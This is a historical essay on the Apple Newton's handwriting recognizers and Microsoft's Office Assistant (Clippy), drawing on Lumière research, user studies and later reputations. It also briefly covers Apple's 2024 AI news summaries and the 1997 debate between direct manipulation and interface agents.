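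The MessagePad's cursive recognizer came from ParaGraph, a company in Moscow. Its president, Stepan Pachikov, recalled in Pen-Based Computing's *A Conversation with ParaGraph's Stepan Pachikov* (1995) that he and his colleagues had listed the 25 most interesting problems in AI and picked cursive handwriting because it needed no equipment. The engineers, at least, therefore regarded their work as AI. The version they showed in 1990 read one word at a time and knew about 4,700 words, all from Beatles songs, because a friend had the lyrics on a floppy disk. When Larry Tesler of Apple tried the program, it misread everything he wrote. Apple still licensed it in July 1991. Pachikov thought the Russians had impressed his hosts by explaining their methods so openly.

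A handwriting recognizer needs some kind of dictionary model, meaning word lists and rules for judging which readings are likely. Larry Yaeger led the Apple team that later built a replacement for ParaGraph's recognizer. His slides *Apple - Newton Handwriting Recognition* (1996) reported that people identified only 90 percent of single characters from Apple's handwriting collection when they couldn't see the rest of the word. At that accuracy, a machine would get all five letters of a five-letter word right only 0.9⁵ ≈ 59 percent of the time. People read whole words much better than that because they know which words to expect.

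The MessagePad's dictionary contained 10,000 words, plus any that the owner added. Yaeger's slides include a news story as the old Newton read it, in which the surname "Zelin" became "retire". To see how that can happen, suppose that a recognizer gives each possible reading a score:

score = fit to the pen strokes × prior probability,

where the prior probability is how likely the word was before anyone looked at the ink. The numbers that follow are invented for illustration. The fit is 0.5 for "Zelin" and only 0.001 for "retire", so the ink favors "Zelin" by 500 to 1. Let *w* be the prior probability that the writer is using a word outside the dictionary. The 10,000 listed words share the remaining 1 − *w* equally, and "Zelin" is one of 100,000 equally likely unlisted words. Then

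score("retire") = 0.001 × (1 − *w*) / 10,000

score("Zelin") = 0.5 × *w* / 100,000.

| *w* | Score of "retire" (× 100 million) | Score of "Zelin" (× 100 million) | Word on the screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | retire |
| 1 percent | 9.9 | 5 | retire |
| 5 percent | 9.5 | 25 | Zelin |

The result changes when *w* is about 2 percent. If *w* is zero, the recognizer cannot output "Zelin" even when the handwriting is perfect, and has to pick the listed word closest to it.

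A higher *w* also makes sloppy writing harder to correct. Suppose someone scribbles "lunch" and the ink looks more like "lvnch", with a fit of 0.3 for "lvnch" and 0.1 for "lunch". With *w* at 5 percent, "lunch" still wins by 63 to 1. If the scribble is so bad that the fit for "lunch" drops to 0.001, "lvnch" wins at 5 percent, but "lunch" would still win at 1 percent. The designer has to decide how many unusual words the dictionary may wrongly replace in order to repair sloppy writing.

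The first Newton relied heavily on a small dictionary. When the writing was unclear or the word wasn't in the dictionary, the Newton produced an unrelated real word. Yaeger recalls in *Neural networks provide robust character recognition for Newton PDAs* that people at Apple called this "The Doonesbury Effect". "Egg freckles" is a fair imitation of it, but "Dlop" is not, because a recognizer that accepts only listed words could never have produced it.

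Errors in dividing up the writing made things worse. Pachikov explained that people leave wide spaces between words at the start of a line and then squeeze in the last words at the edge of the screen, where the recognizer read several words as one.

Pachikov blamed Apple for much of this. Apple's secrecy had forced ParaGraph to work "absolutely blind", with no description of the device. ParaGraph's system could also read character by character without a dictionary, which would have helped with names, but he said Apple had ignored the suggestion to use this mode. Pachikov was still selling the recognizer, so he had a reason to blame Apple. Time's reviewer, who bought an unused 1993 MessagePad in 2012, found an option for words outside the dictionary, but it never worked for him.

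Apple had some warning before the launch. Phil Baker, who led the team behind the second model, told Time he became worried when he saw the marketing manager adding words to the dictionary by hand an hour before the demonstration. The Georgetown researchers had also fitted their dictionary to the sentences they planned to show, but Apple's customers could take the machine home and write whatever they liked.

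### The second recognizer

Yaeger, Brandyn Webb and Richard Lyon took a different approach in Apple's research laboratory. They limited the task to printed letters and required the writer to lift the pen between letters. Apple first shipped their recognizer in December 1995, in MessagePad 120 units with version 2.0 of the Newton's operating system.

The program begins by grouping pen strokes into possible characters, without yet deciding which grouping is right. The strokes of a handwritten "dog" could also be read as "clog", "cbg" or even "%g", depending on whether the round stroke and the tall one belong together.

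A neural network then estimates how likely each group of strokes is to be each of 95 characters. Its inputs are a small image of the group, the direction of the pen along each stroke, the number of strokes and the group's ratio of width to height.

Finally, the program searches for the sequence of characters that best fits all the ink, dropping unpromising sequences as it goes. It uses word lists, lists of prefixes and suffixes, and patterns for items such as dates and telephone numbers. It also considers arbitrary strings of letters and symbols alongside the dictionary words, but gives them a low prior probability. The team called this a "weakly applied" dictionary model, which means a small positive *w* in the example. Pen-Based Computing described the result as "dictionary-aided, but not dictionary based" and put the new dictionary at about 30,000 words.

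The recognizer had to run on a handheld computer. It occupied about 200 kilobytes of permanent memory and read roughly four characters a second.

The team's most instructive experiment made the neural network worse at recognizing characters. During training, the network normally receives each character with a target output of 1 for the correct character and 0 for the other 94. With so many zeros, it learns to assign almost all the probability to a single character even when the ink is ambiguous. If it then gives the correct third letter of a word a probability near zero, the search will reject the correct word, however well the other letters fit.

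The team therefore reduced the penalty for giving some probability to the wrong characters. If *p* is the true probability of a character and *A* is the fraction of the penalty that remains, the network's output approaches

y = p / (A + p(1 − A)).

With the full penalty, *A* is 1 and the output equals *p*. With *A* at 0.11, a character whose true probability is 1 percent gets an output of about 0.08, and one at 90 percent gets about 0.99. The more likely character's advantage falls from a factor of 90 to about 12, so a good fit elsewhere in the word can overcome it.

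In the comparison Yaeger presented, character errors rose from 9.5 to 12.4 percent, but word errors fell from 31.6 to 22.7 percent. If the search had used only the network's first choice for each letter, word errors should have risen too, from about 39 to 48 percent for five-letter words with independent errors. Word errors fell because the search could now use second and third choices.

The team cautioned that the experiment was several years old and did not represent the product's accuracy. They had also used an unusually strong setting, which exaggerated the loss in character accuracy. At ordinary settings, Yaeger puts that loss at around one percent and the reduction in word errors at about 30 percent. The trade is worth making because the user sees only the finished words, not the network's letter errors that the search corrects.

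Even the word error rate doesn't capture all of the improvement. Yaeger's slides show how each recognizer read the same news story, about activists who swapped the voice boxes of talking dolls. The new one turned "Barbie" into "Parbie", and the old one turned it into "Bobbie". Each counts as one wrong word, but most readers can tell what "Parbie" should be. The old recognizer also changed "anonymous" to "autonomous" in a sentence about a member of the group who "wished to remain anonymous", a mistake that readers can't find by looking for misspelled words. The sample came from the team that built the new recognizer, so it is an example of the difference rather than a measurement of it.

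To compare the recognizers more fairly, Yaeger composed *Test Drive1*, a paragraph about a terrible speller. He used only words from the old Newton's dictionary so that his own recognizer's larger vocabulary would not give it an advantage. He noted that the original recognizer had become much better over time. His team kept the complete set of *Doonesbury* strips on the wall as a reminder of what could happen to them.

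The Newton team avoided claiming an overall accuracy because no two companies tested on the same handwriting. Reports from users and some personal testing suggested that 97 to 98 percent of words were recognized correctly in regular use. In *Apple-Newton Handwriting Recognition*, Yaeger recalls a contest with Yann LeCun, a prominent neural network researcher whose team at AT&T Bell Labs had also built a recognizer. Each man wrote the same paragraph on his own device and corrected it until it had no errors. By his own account, Yaeger won easily.

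### Why the repair did not restore the Newton's reputation

The second recognizer arrived 28 months after the first. Gavin Ivester, who ran the Newton's industrial design, thought that character recognition had become a joy to use but that the product never really got a second look.

The New York Times reported on improvements to the Newton under the headlines "Apple's Newton Reborn: Will It Still the Critics?" in March 1994 and "Apple's Newton Poised for a Rebirth" about a year and a half later. The 1994 model still used a recognizer from ParaGraph. Only the second article reported a real change, and readers who had believed the first headline had reason to ignore it by then.

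A skeptic who tried the new model in a shop might also have come away unconvinced. Complete novices, who wrote on glass with a metal pen and had unclear instructions, could have as few as 80 percent of their words recognized correctly, and that many errors is enough to confirm a joke the shopper already knows. Yaeger concludes in his slides that accuracy on a stranger's first attempt determines how people see the product in a store, while accuracy for the individual owner determines what they tell their friends.

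Yaeger's team found that training the network further on one person's writing cut character errors by half to four-fifths for the three people they tested. Apple left this training out of the product because the device had too little memory, and later gave priority to European characters and connected letters. The test was old and at least two of the three people had difficult handwriting, so the average owner would probably have gained less.

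People also judge handwriting recognition harshly. Pachikov's 70-year-old mother, who had hardly ever seen a computer, was very impressed when his program added up numbers in a spreadsheet, but not when it read his name, because she could do that herself. Buyers who compare a recognizer with their own ability to read have little patience with its mistakes and may suspect the rest of the product too.

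### What ended the Newton

Poor handwriting recognition explains the jokes about the Newton in 1993 better than it explains why Apple ended the line in 1998. By then the recognizer was good, and so was the battery life, another early complaint. Route Fifty's *Jot notes, check e-mail, travel light with MessagePad* (1997) reported that the battery lasted 16 to 20 hours under heavy use, six or seven times as long as a notebook computer's.

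The Newton got bigger and more expensive. The original MessagePad was about the size of a videocassette, so it fit in a coat pocket but not a shirt pocket. The last model, the MessagePad 2100, was taller, wider and thicker. It started at $1,000, and the hardware and software for exchanging data with a PC still cost extra.

Palm Computing's Palm Pilot of 1996 was small, started at $299 and came with a docking station for synchronizing with a PC. For text, Palm replaced ordinary handwriting with Graffiti, an alphabet of simplified characters that the owner had to learn and enter one at a time. This removed most of the ambiguity that makes handwriting hard to read. Pachikov thought it unfair to compare Graffiti with ParaGraph's technology, but he conceded that Palm's people understood psychology better, since they had seen that customers would agree to write differently.

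The Pilot succeeded where the Newton had not, but Palm had changed the price, size, alphabet and PC connection at once, so its success doesn't show which change mattered most. Palm had first offered the new alphabet, Graffiti, as software for the Newton, and an Apple division distributed it, but Graffiti alone was evidently not enough to make the Newton succeed. Time's reviewer found it nearly flawless on his 1993 machine and thought it could have changed the Newton's early history if Apple had installed it on every unit. As an optional extra, it reached only people who already owned a Newton. Microsoft's Tablet PC, a later attempt to popularize handwritten input, also failed to catch on, which suggests that demand may have been weak however well the software worked.

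Steve Jobs, who had returned to run Apple, discontinued the Newton on February 27, 1998. In Apple's announcement (1998), he said the company had to focus its software development on the Macintosh. Newton enthusiasts suspected he was acting on a grudge against Sculley, who had forced him out in 1985. Mat Honan of Wired wrote that the Newton "was violently murdered" (quoted in MacDailyNews, *Remembering Apple Newton's prophetic failure and lasting impact*, 2013). But Jobs kept other products from Sculley's time, such as the PowerBook and QuickTime, and other Apple executives had for years considered closing or selling the Newton business.

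Apple was in financial trouble and had little reason to keep an expensive product line that had never found a large market. Poor handwriting recognition contributed to the Newton's weak position by spoiling its launch, and the Science Museum Group's *Apple Newton MessagePad with case* reasonably lists it as one of several factors. There were signs of stronger sales near the end. In MacTech's *Apple MessagePad 2000 Sales Booming Less Than A Month After Product Ships*, the president of a chain of Newton shops claimed that he couldn't keep the 1997 model in stock, though he had a commercial interest in saying so.

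After the Newton was discontinued, Apple built Yaeger's recognizer into Mac OS X 10.2 under the name Inkwell. The company that had suffered most from the Newton's reputation was therefore willing to use a neural network for handwriting again. The Newton's reputation was severely damaged, and this hurt other pen computers to some extent, but there is much less evidence that it hurt the reputation of AI.

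### Apple's summaries of the news

Apple had a similar embarrassment three decades later. In late 2024 it began using a language model to condense iPhone notifications into a line or two. That December the BBC complained about a summary under its name that falsely stated that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing the insurance executive Brian Thompson, had shot himself. The BBC had never reported this. Another summary, of New York Times alerts, stated that Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, had been arrested, when the International Criminal Court had only issued a warrant. In January a third called Luke Littler the world darts champion before he had played the final.

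The first Newton's dictionary ensured that the output consisted of real words, and a language model makes it very likely that a summary will read like a real headline, so in both cases a wrong result can look finished. A Newton owner could recognize an error because he knew what he had written, whereas an iPhone owner had to open the article, or already know the news, to discover that a summary was false. The publishers noticed quickly because their credibility was at stake, although they had not written the summaries and could not correct them.

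Apple first promised to make clearer which notifications were summaries. In mid-January 2025, about five weeks after the BBC's complaint, it suspended summaries for news and entertainment apps in a test version of iOS 18.3, and released the update to everyone later that month. It also put the remaining summaries in italics. Apple could act this fast because an iPhone works without summaries, whereas handwriting was the Newton's main method of input. News summaries returned in September 2025 with iOS 26 as an optional feature, with a warning that summarizing may change the meaning of a headline.

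## Microsoft Bob, the Office Assistant and help that nobody asked for

Clippy, Microsoft's Office Assistant, interrupted people who hadn't asked for help, whereas the Newton tried to read handwriting only when its owner asked it to. Microsoft had consulted psychologists about Clippy and run more user tests on it than on any earlier Office feature.

### The theory behind the characters

Clifford Nass and Byron Reeves of Stanford University argued that people treat computers much as they treat other people. *Anthropomorphism, Agency, & Ethopoeia* describes an early experiment in which people who knew computers well applied ordinary social rules to them. They trusted a computer's praise more when it praised another computer than when it praised itself, and they found its criticism less friendly when it criticized another computer than when it criticized itself. Hearing different voices was enough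 to make people respond as if to separate individuals.

A social interface applies this idea by presenting a program as a character with a personality. Steven Sinofsky, who led the design of Office 97, recalls in *042. Clippy, The F\*cking Clown* that the theory also seemed to explain why computers frustrated people. Many people believed computers were smarter than them, so using one felt like dealing with a brilliant but impatient person. Microsoft hoped a friendly character would change that feeling.

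The theory gives only weak support for that hope. The experiment produced a social response with very few cues, so it offered no particular reason to add a cartoon character. If people judge software by the rules of good manners, they will also take offense when it is rude. The similarity between how people treat software and how they treat each other also has limits, since people talk differently to a program than to someone they believe is human.

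Microsoft first tried characters in a word processor and a drawing program for children, where a lanky purple guide named McZee handled every command. Microsoft Bob brought the approach to adults in 1995. One of its two leaders, Karen Fries, had written a paper on "seductive interfaces" with Nass and Reeves in 1994. In Bob's cartoon house, people clicked on a checkbook to manage their money or on a pad of paper to write a letter. The programs had some depth; for a complaint about lost luggage, Bob supplied a sample letter and filled in the airline's address from a built-in list.

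Bob got wide, favorable coverage at its launch in January 1995, including on morning television, but sold badly. Sinofsky blames technically minded people who would not accept a veneer over Windows. SIGCIS's *A Light-Hearted Interlude with Clippy*, a short history of the Assistant, adds that adults found the house interface belittling and that the messiness of Windows showed through it. Users also could not turn off Bob's animated helpers.

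Sinofsky's team concluded from this that Office should not become a cartoon world and that nobody should have to go through a character to use an ordinary command. In Salon's *Tough Room for the 'Toons* (May 1997), Sinofsky conceded that people's wish to escape was among the most important things Microsoft had learned from Bob. The team did not conclude that adults at work might not want an animated character at all.

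### Building the office expert into Office

Office had so many commands that customers wrote to Microsoft asking for features that Office already had. Sinofsky noticed that people got things done by finding the one colleague who had mastered the software, whom he calls the guru, and he wanted to build that kind of help into the product.

A human guru can answer a vague question, so the Assistant had to accept questions in ordinary English. Microsoft had already built this feature for Office 95 as the Answer Wizard, which could connect "how to print sideways" with the landscape setting in the print dialog. A guru also watches people work and notices where they went wrong, so the Assistant had to infer a user's goal from clicks and keystrokes. Finally, a guru has a reassuring manner, which the character was meant to provide.

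The designers also had the character deliver routine messages, such as the prompt to save a file. Sinofsky calls this the riskiest decision of all because it put the Assistant into everybody's daily work, including that of people who never needed help.

Bill Gates disliked the character from the beginning and called it a clown. In meetings he acted out a user who keeps clicking "next" to make a chart and finally wants the clown out of the way. The programmers put the initials of his ruder name for it into their code.

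### What Lumière could do

The research on inferring users' goals came from Lumière, a project that Eric Horvitz and his colleagues began at Microsoft Research in 1993. They showed the Office division a prototype for Excel in January 1994. *The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 1998) describes how the team started by finding out whether human experts could infer those goals.

The researchers used a "Wizard of Oz" design, in which a hidden person plays the part of the machine. People with different levels of skill worked on tasks in Excel. The researchers told them that an experimental help system would follow their activity, sometimes guess how to help, and show its advice on a second monitor. The advice actually came from Excel experts in a soundproofed room, who could see the user's screen, mouse movements and typing but did not know the tasks.

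The experts could often work out what a user was trying to do, but they found it hard and were usually unsure both of the goal and of whether advice would be worth giving. Bad advice did more harm than one might expect from a system described as experimental. Users read it carefully, took it seriously and began trying the features it mentioned. Seeing this, the experts concluded that they had guessed right and sent more advice of the same kind, which misled the user further. With practice they learned to offer advice less often, to begin with "if you are trying to do x" and to break their advice into small steps.

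The sessions also showed the researchers what evidence the experts relied on:

- searching, such as opening one menu after another
- dwelling on one object or passage
- a sudden pause after steady work
- undoing a command or closing a dialog box right after opening it
- doing something the long way when a shortcut exists
- the content of the document itself, which the early prototypes mostly left aside

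Lumière combined such clues in a Bayesian model, which starts with a probability for each explanation and revises it as evidence arrives. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an Excel user wants help 10 percent of the time, and that users pause in 60 percent of cases when they want help and 20 percent when they don't. A pause then raises the probability that the user wants help from 10 to 25 percent. Suppose the user has also been searching through menus, which half of users who want help do, compared with a tenth of the others. If the two clues are otherwise independent, the probability rises to about 63 percent. Neither clue is strong evidence alone, because people also pause when the telephone rings. The researchers therefore included distraction in their model, along with the difficulty of the task and the user's expertise.

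To collect evidence, the Excel developers had to build a special version that reported mouse and keyboard actions. The researchers then wrote a small language for turning these actions into patterns with names such as "menu surfing" and "mouse meandering". The model gave older evidence less weight, and for some clues the experts estimated a half-life, measured in user actions.

The prototype covered about 40 problems that people have with Excel and estimated how likely each one was. It separately estimated how likely the user was to want help at that moment. If the second estimate exceeded a threshold, a small window opened with a suggestion. In one demonstration, the window opened after the user had searched several menus, selected the whole spreadsheet and paused.

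*Lumiere Project*, Horvitz's own account, describes a "volume control" that appeared with every suggestion and let the user set the threshold on a slider from "bother me less" to "bother me more". The suggestion window did not take over the keyboard. If the user ignored it, it closed by itself with the words "Sorry for the Bother", and the same help did not return until the likely problem had changed. The prototype could also offer no help during a session and then list topics worth reading about at the end. Horvitz later developed a formula and a set of design principles for deciding whether to offer help.

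### What Microsoft shipped

Horvitz and his colleagues listed the differences between the prototype and the Office Assistant in their 1998 paper:

| | Lumière prototype for Excel | Assistant in Office 97 |
|---|---|---|
| Range | About 40 problems | Up to thousands of goals in each program, with shallower models |
| User's skill | Stored record of tasks completed and help topics read | No stored profile and no reasoning about competence |
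| Evidence from actions | Combinations of events over time | A few simple, recent actions |
| Typed questions | Interpreted together with recent actions | Interpreted separately |
| Decision to interrupt | Probability that the user wants help, against a threshold set by the user | Left out |

In Office 97, the Bayesian system ran only when a user asked for help. The Office team added a fairly simple set of rules that brought the character forward with tips, and according to Salon, its periodic tips were essentially random. A program that interrupts people needs to judge whether they want to be interrupted. Microsoft's own researchers had designed a way to do this, but the shipped Assistant did not include it. *Making Agents Less Annoying* (2004) called it ironic that a product with this reputation descended from a prototype with a volume control.

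The most famous rule applied when someone opened a new document in Word, typed "Dear" and a name, and pressed return. The character said that it looked as if the user was writing a letter and offered help. Anyone who accepted got a complicated wizard, a series of screens with options for formatting a letter, and most people left most of the options alone. The team thought the change would do no harm because Word had already been giving the same tip in a yellow bar across the top of the screen, but Sinofsky now calls it "really the mistake".

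The rule was probably right about the goal nearly every time, since a person who types "Dear Anna" is writing a letter. But it did not account for whether that person wanted help, which Lumière treated as a separate question. Most adults can write a letter without help. In The Harvard Crimson's *What Not to Do With a Paper Clip*, a student said he had learned how in second grade. Better recognition of letters would therefore not have solved the problem. If someone writes five letters a week and could use advice only on the first letter, the rule produces one useful offer and roughly 250 false alarms in a year.

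### Why the tests did not catch it

Starting in early 1994, the team tested the character in several countries, varying its size, its noises and how often it appeared. The team also compared candidate characters in shopping mall tests, and two veteran Disney animators, Frank Thomas and Ollie Johnston, advised on the animation. Sinofsky writes that people behind the one-way glass were almost always surprised and praised the feature more often than anyone would now believe.

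These tests may well have been accurate about first impressions. The SIGCIS history quotes Chris Pratley, a Microsoft engineer, as saying that the designers had optimized the Assistant for first-time use. But a tip that is charming at first can be maddening within days, and a laboratory session ends too soon to show that change.

Many experienced users who saw early versions wanted to turn the character off at once, while others thought it might suit somebody less technical. The team responded with settings that let people switch it off. Experts knew where to find these settings, but the character still appeared when everyone else opened the program. People who think a feature is bad for beginners also tend to advise beginners against it.

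The Office Assistant caused trouble both by making errors and by starting conversations while people were in the middle of a sentence. Word's spelling checker also raises false alarms, because it underlines any word missing from its dictionary, including many correctly spelled names, but the writer can deal with the red line later or ignore it.

### Who was to blame

Horvitz writes that when his group heard of the plan for rule-based tips, they worried that the tips would distract people. They hoped that later versions would use their method for deciding when to interrupt, and would show the tips in windows that users did not have to dismiss. Some years after the launch, he told The Economist that Microsoft had not used enough of the technology.

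Sinofsky took this badly because he considered the Assistant as much the researchers' work as his own. In his view the AI "proved inadequate at the time" because Office had too many commands, and users faced too many choices at any moment, for a program to guess usefully. He also thinks that even a human guru finds it hard to judge when to interrupt.

The Wizard of Oz sessions partly support Sinofsky's view. If experts watching the whole screen were often unsure what an Excel user wanted, software that saw only part of that evidence would not have done better across all of Office. The 1998 paper gives no figures on how often the prototype guessed right or how often people welcomed its interruptions, so Horvitz's confidence in it rested on demonstrations.

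The letter tip, which Sinofsky names as the decisive error, is poor evidence against the AI because a fixed rule produced it. Office's designers could have improved the tip without better inference by making it easier to ignore or leaving it in its yellow bar. Microsoft never released the full Lumière to Office's customers, so it is unknown whether it would have made the Assistant succeed.

Responsibility for the character and the mathematics does not divide neatly between the Office team and the researchers. Horvitz's group had animated its own character early in the Lumière project. In 1997, when complaints were already coming in, Horvitz and Sinofsky gave Salon much the same defense, that this was only a first version.

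### What users disliked

Within months of the launch, Salon reported complaints from online discussion groups. People called the character "pesky" and "abysmally cheerful", and one said that meeting a grinning cartoon when already stuck and irritated was a slap in the face. Sinofsky replied that such groups were a poor sample and that the feedback was overwhelmingly positive. He was right about the sample, but the best later survey does not support his claim about the feedback.

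*End-user adoption of animated interface agents in everyday work applications* (Serenko, Bontis and Detlor, 2007) reports a survey of 261 senior business students at a North American university who used Office heavily. On scales of 1 to 7, their average ratings of the animated assistants were 3.34 for usefulness, 3.32 for enjoyment and 3.13 for intention to use them. All three are below the midpoint of 4, which suggests mild dislike more than the hatred expressed in jokes about the assistants. Students who liked trying new technology enjoyed the assistants slightly less than others did, and those who liked animated films enjoyed them slightly more. Microsoft had designed the assistants for nervous beginners, who may have liked them better than these students did.

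For his 2003 thesis, *Why People Hate the Paperclip*, Stanford student Luke Swartz interviewed Word users and ran an experiment with different assistants to find out whether the idea or the execution was at fault. According to The Harvard Crimson, he concluded that both were. The paperclip made people feel they had lost control of the program and broke ordinary rules of etiquette, and its main fault was the letter tip. Some interviewees found the paperclip helpful or entertaining. Swartz also reports in the abstract that the label on an assistant, including the user's own mental label for it, affected how people judged it.

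The theory of Nass and Reeves would have led one to look at etiquette. Reeves later helped show that people felt more anxious and made more mistakes when an animated character monitored them than when it ignored them.

### Experiments with a better assistant

In *Be Quiet?* (2003), Xiao, Catrambone and Stasko of Georgia Tech tested whether people object to all unrequested help or only to bad help. They built a text editor with no menus and no mouse, so all 49 student participants had to learn its key combinations. The participants then made 25 changes to a document. One group had a printed list of commands, a second could ask a talking face on the screen questions aloud, and a third had the same face but also got unrequested suggestions.

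A hidden experimenter controlled the face and followed strict rules. The face made a suggestion only if the participant was doing something the long way or if the next step was obvious, such as pasting after copying. It never suggested a command that the participant had already used or asked about, and it suggested each command at most once.

The suggestions had no clear effect on speed. The three groups averaged between 805 and 874 seconds, and the differences were well within chance. But 12 of the 15 participants who got suggestions reacted favorably to them, and the group tended to agree that the suggestions had come at the right time, with an average rating of 1.7 on a scale where 1 meant strong agreement. Only four of the 18 people whose assistant just answered questions liked the idea of adding suggestions.

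All the participants who had worked with an assistant knew Clippy and had decidedly negative opinions of it. One compared it to a stalker. Xiao and colleagues suspect that memories of Clippy made 18 participants wary of suggestions they had never seen. If so, this would be a small case of one product's bad reputation affecting how people view another. The participants may also just dislike the thought of interruptions. Either way, the prejudice was shallow, because people with the same memories came to like unrequested help after about 15 minutes of getting it at the right moments.

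The same team then deliberately made the assistant less competent for some users. In *An Empirical Study of the Effect of Agent Competence on User Performance*, Xiao, Stasko and Catrambone (2004) assigned 51 students to five groups. For the first group, the assistant answered correctly and made relevant suggestions. It gave wrong answers to two in five questions for the second group and to half of the questions for the third. For the fourth group, its answers were correct but half of its suggestions were irrelevant. The fifth group got the competent assistant and a help screen.

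The group that got wrong answers half the time rated the answers' usefulness at 4.6 out of 7, compared with 6.4 for the competent assistant. When two in five answers were wrong, people often blamed themselves for mumbling or phrasing the question badly, if the assistant answered correctly when they asked again. Irrelevant suggestions mattered much less. Ratings of the suggestions did not differ reliably between groups, and nobody in the group that got irrelevant ones dismissed them as unhelpful.

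This seems to contradict the history of Clippy, which annoyed users with irrelevant suggestions. But the groups had only about ten people each, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. The sessions also lasted less than half an hour, while Office users had the paperclip for years. Four participants pointed out another difference: they could ignore a spoken suggestion and go on typing, whereas Clippy put a box on the screen that they had to deal with. Horvitz's group had wanted to avoid such boxes for the same reason.

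Nine of the 31 people who got only relevant suggestions still thought that some were irrelevant, most often because the advice arrived after they had already done the job the slow way. How annoying people found the assistant depended somewhat on its voice and little on its competence. A few said they had come to accept the Office Assistant by changing the paperclip into a cat or a dog.

More recent work with language models also suggests that the idea of offering unrequested help was better than its 1997 execution. *Need Help?* reports significant benefits from a randomized experiment with an assistant that volunteers suggestions to programmers. Programmers are easier to help than letter writers because their code gives the assistant a lot of information about what they are trying to do.

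### Did anyone think it was AI?

Clippy could hurt the reputation of AI only if people saw it as AI, and some journalists did. Salon described the paperclip as the visible tip of an ambitious AI framework and compared Microsoft's promises with what AI researchers had been saying for 40 years. Horvitz said he was very optimistic, and the article ended with "They always are." In 2001, Reuters reported in *Microsoft's 'Clippy' to pitch in for new Office* that the Assistant used complex algorithms from Microsoft's research arm to infer what a user was doing.

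Users quoted in Salon and in the Georgia Tech interviews complained that the character was cute, intrusive or hard to get rid of. Sinofsky writes that once the team had an animated figure, it was obvious that any controversy would be about the figure and not the help. These complaints suggest that users did not think of the character as artificial intelligence, but no survey from the period seems to have asked them.

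If users blamed the cartoon assistant and its interruptions, they were more accurate than the journalists who blamed AI. The AI in Office 97 responded only when users asked a question, and the interruptions came from simple rules that any programmer could have written in an afternoon.

Character and autonomy may still have made the blame worse. *Are interface agents scapegoats?*, a 2007 experiment with 202 Office users, found that users blamed an assistant more for its failures the more independently it acted. People are more likely to blame a paperclip character that appears uninvited, as they would a person, than a help menu that gives the same poor answer.

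Among specialists, the Office Assistant also damaged the reputation of interface agents, meaning software characters that help people use a program. Xiao and colleagues wrote in 2004 of the cloud it had cast on the future of such agents, and they ran their experiments partly to show that this was undeserved. The damage did not extend to the Bayesian methods that Horvitz's group had used.

### Retirement

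Microsoft kept the Assistant and improved it in the next version of Office. On April 11, 2001, the company announced that Office XP would come with the character turned off. Lisa Gurry, a Microsoft product manager, said the new Office was so easy to use that Clippy was "no longer necessary, or useful" (Microsoft, 2001). The company made a joke of it and invited people who hated Clippy to vent on a website. When Office XP went on sale in New York that May, Bill Gates and Amazon's Jeff Bezos said goodbye to the paperclip on stage.

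The campaign cleverly used Clippy's failure to advertise the next version, but it also publicized the failure to people who had not noticed it. Users could still turn the character on until Office 2007, which removed it.

The Assistant seems to have done Microsoft little harm. Office continued to dominate its market, and Sinofsky says he got far more grief outside the company than inside. His low point came in a hotel room, when he watched the host of his favorite late-night show joke about the paperclip and the audience cheer its violent end.

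### How the paperclip became likeable

University students used to ask Sinofsky snide questions about Clippy on his recruiting trips. Within a year or two of its retirement, they were telling him that they missed it, or remembered it from their mother's computer at work. By then they no longer had to use it, and some had used it as children, when they didn't need help writing letters.

Affection for Clippy did not replace its old reputation. When Microsoft presented its plans for software "bots" in March 2016, Fortune (2016) reported that all anyone of a certain age could think of was a souped-up Clippy. Fifteen years after the assistant's retirement, its name was still shorthand for doubt about a new one. Microsoft itself was ambivalent, bringing the paperclip back in March 2019 and removing it within a day, as Newcomb (2019) recounts in *Microsoft Revived and Killed Clippy*.

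Baym, Shifman and colleagues (2019), in *Intelligent Failures*, collected 1,148 Clippy memes, 340 of them distinct, from five websites. In these jokes the paperclip often knows the user's most private thoughts but doesn't know how to behave. It is most competent when helping people insult others or harm themselves. Baym and colleagues argue that people use Clippy to criticize present-day assistants such as Alexa and Siri. They describe it as the original digital assistant that understood natural language, which makes it part of the history of AI. Few of its users thought of it that way in 1997. A product can thus become associated with AI long after it fails, when a newer technology makes the resemblance obvious.

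By early 2023, Microsoft was comfortable inviting comparisons between Clippy and its new AI search engine. The paperclip appeared briefly in the presentation that introduced the search engine, according to Fast Company's *Why the ghost of Clippy haunts today's AI chatbots*.

In August 2025, Louis Rossmann, a repair technician who campaigns for consumers' rights on YouTube, asked people to make Clippy their profile picture as a protest against technology companies. He argued that Clippy had been annoying but was only meant to help, and had not harvested anyone's data. In 1997 Salon had called the same character a step in a "decidedly Orwellian direction" because it watched what people did, but noticing the word "Dear" looked innocent compared with the data collection that came later.

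Clippy's reputation improved although the software did not, the reverse of what happened to the Newton. In both cases people were judging the product from memory, and the memory of an annoyance fades once the annoyance stops. It also helped that Clippy was harmless. An unwanted tip about writing a letter wasted a few seconds, and people would probably not have grown as fond of a product that had cost them money or insulted them in public.

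In October 2025 Microsoft again gave an assistant a face. Mico, an animated blob that changes color and expression, appears when people talk aloud to Copilot, the company's AI assistant. Users can turn it off, and if they tap it often enough it turns into Clippy. The joke depends on people now remembering the paperclip fondly. Tom's Hardware's *Clippy, Microsoft's hapless Office assistant, was retired 25 years ago today* (2026) attributed that fondness to nostalgia and argued that the paperclip's irritating spirit survives in more than 100 Microsoft products and features called Copilot.

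## When an assistant should act and the rules designers drew up

Within months of Office 97's release, two researchers were publicly debating whether software should take the initiative at all. Two years later Eric Horvitz, whose Lumière project was the basis for parts of the Office Assistant, proposed a way to decide case by case whether it should.

### Control or delegation

Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland and Pattie Maes of MIT debated at two conferences in early 1997. *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) sets out both positions.

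Shneiderman defended direct manipulation, his own term for interfaces in which people point at visible objects, see the result at once and can reverse it. His best example was a chart of 4,700 young offenders in Maryland, which plotted their ages against the days it took to decide on a treatment plan. His team suspected a bug when odd yellow lines appeared, but clicking on them revealed a group of drug arrests from one county on a single day. Nobody had thought to look for this pattern, so nobody could have programmed software to find it.

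Shneiderman was also concerned that people who can't predict what a program will do can't take responsibility for the results, and lose the satisfaction of having done the job themselves. The press release for CHI 97 (1997), the second of the two conferences, summarized his side's view as "what most people want is control and a sense of accomplishment". He named Microsoft Bob as a failed attempt at a social interface.

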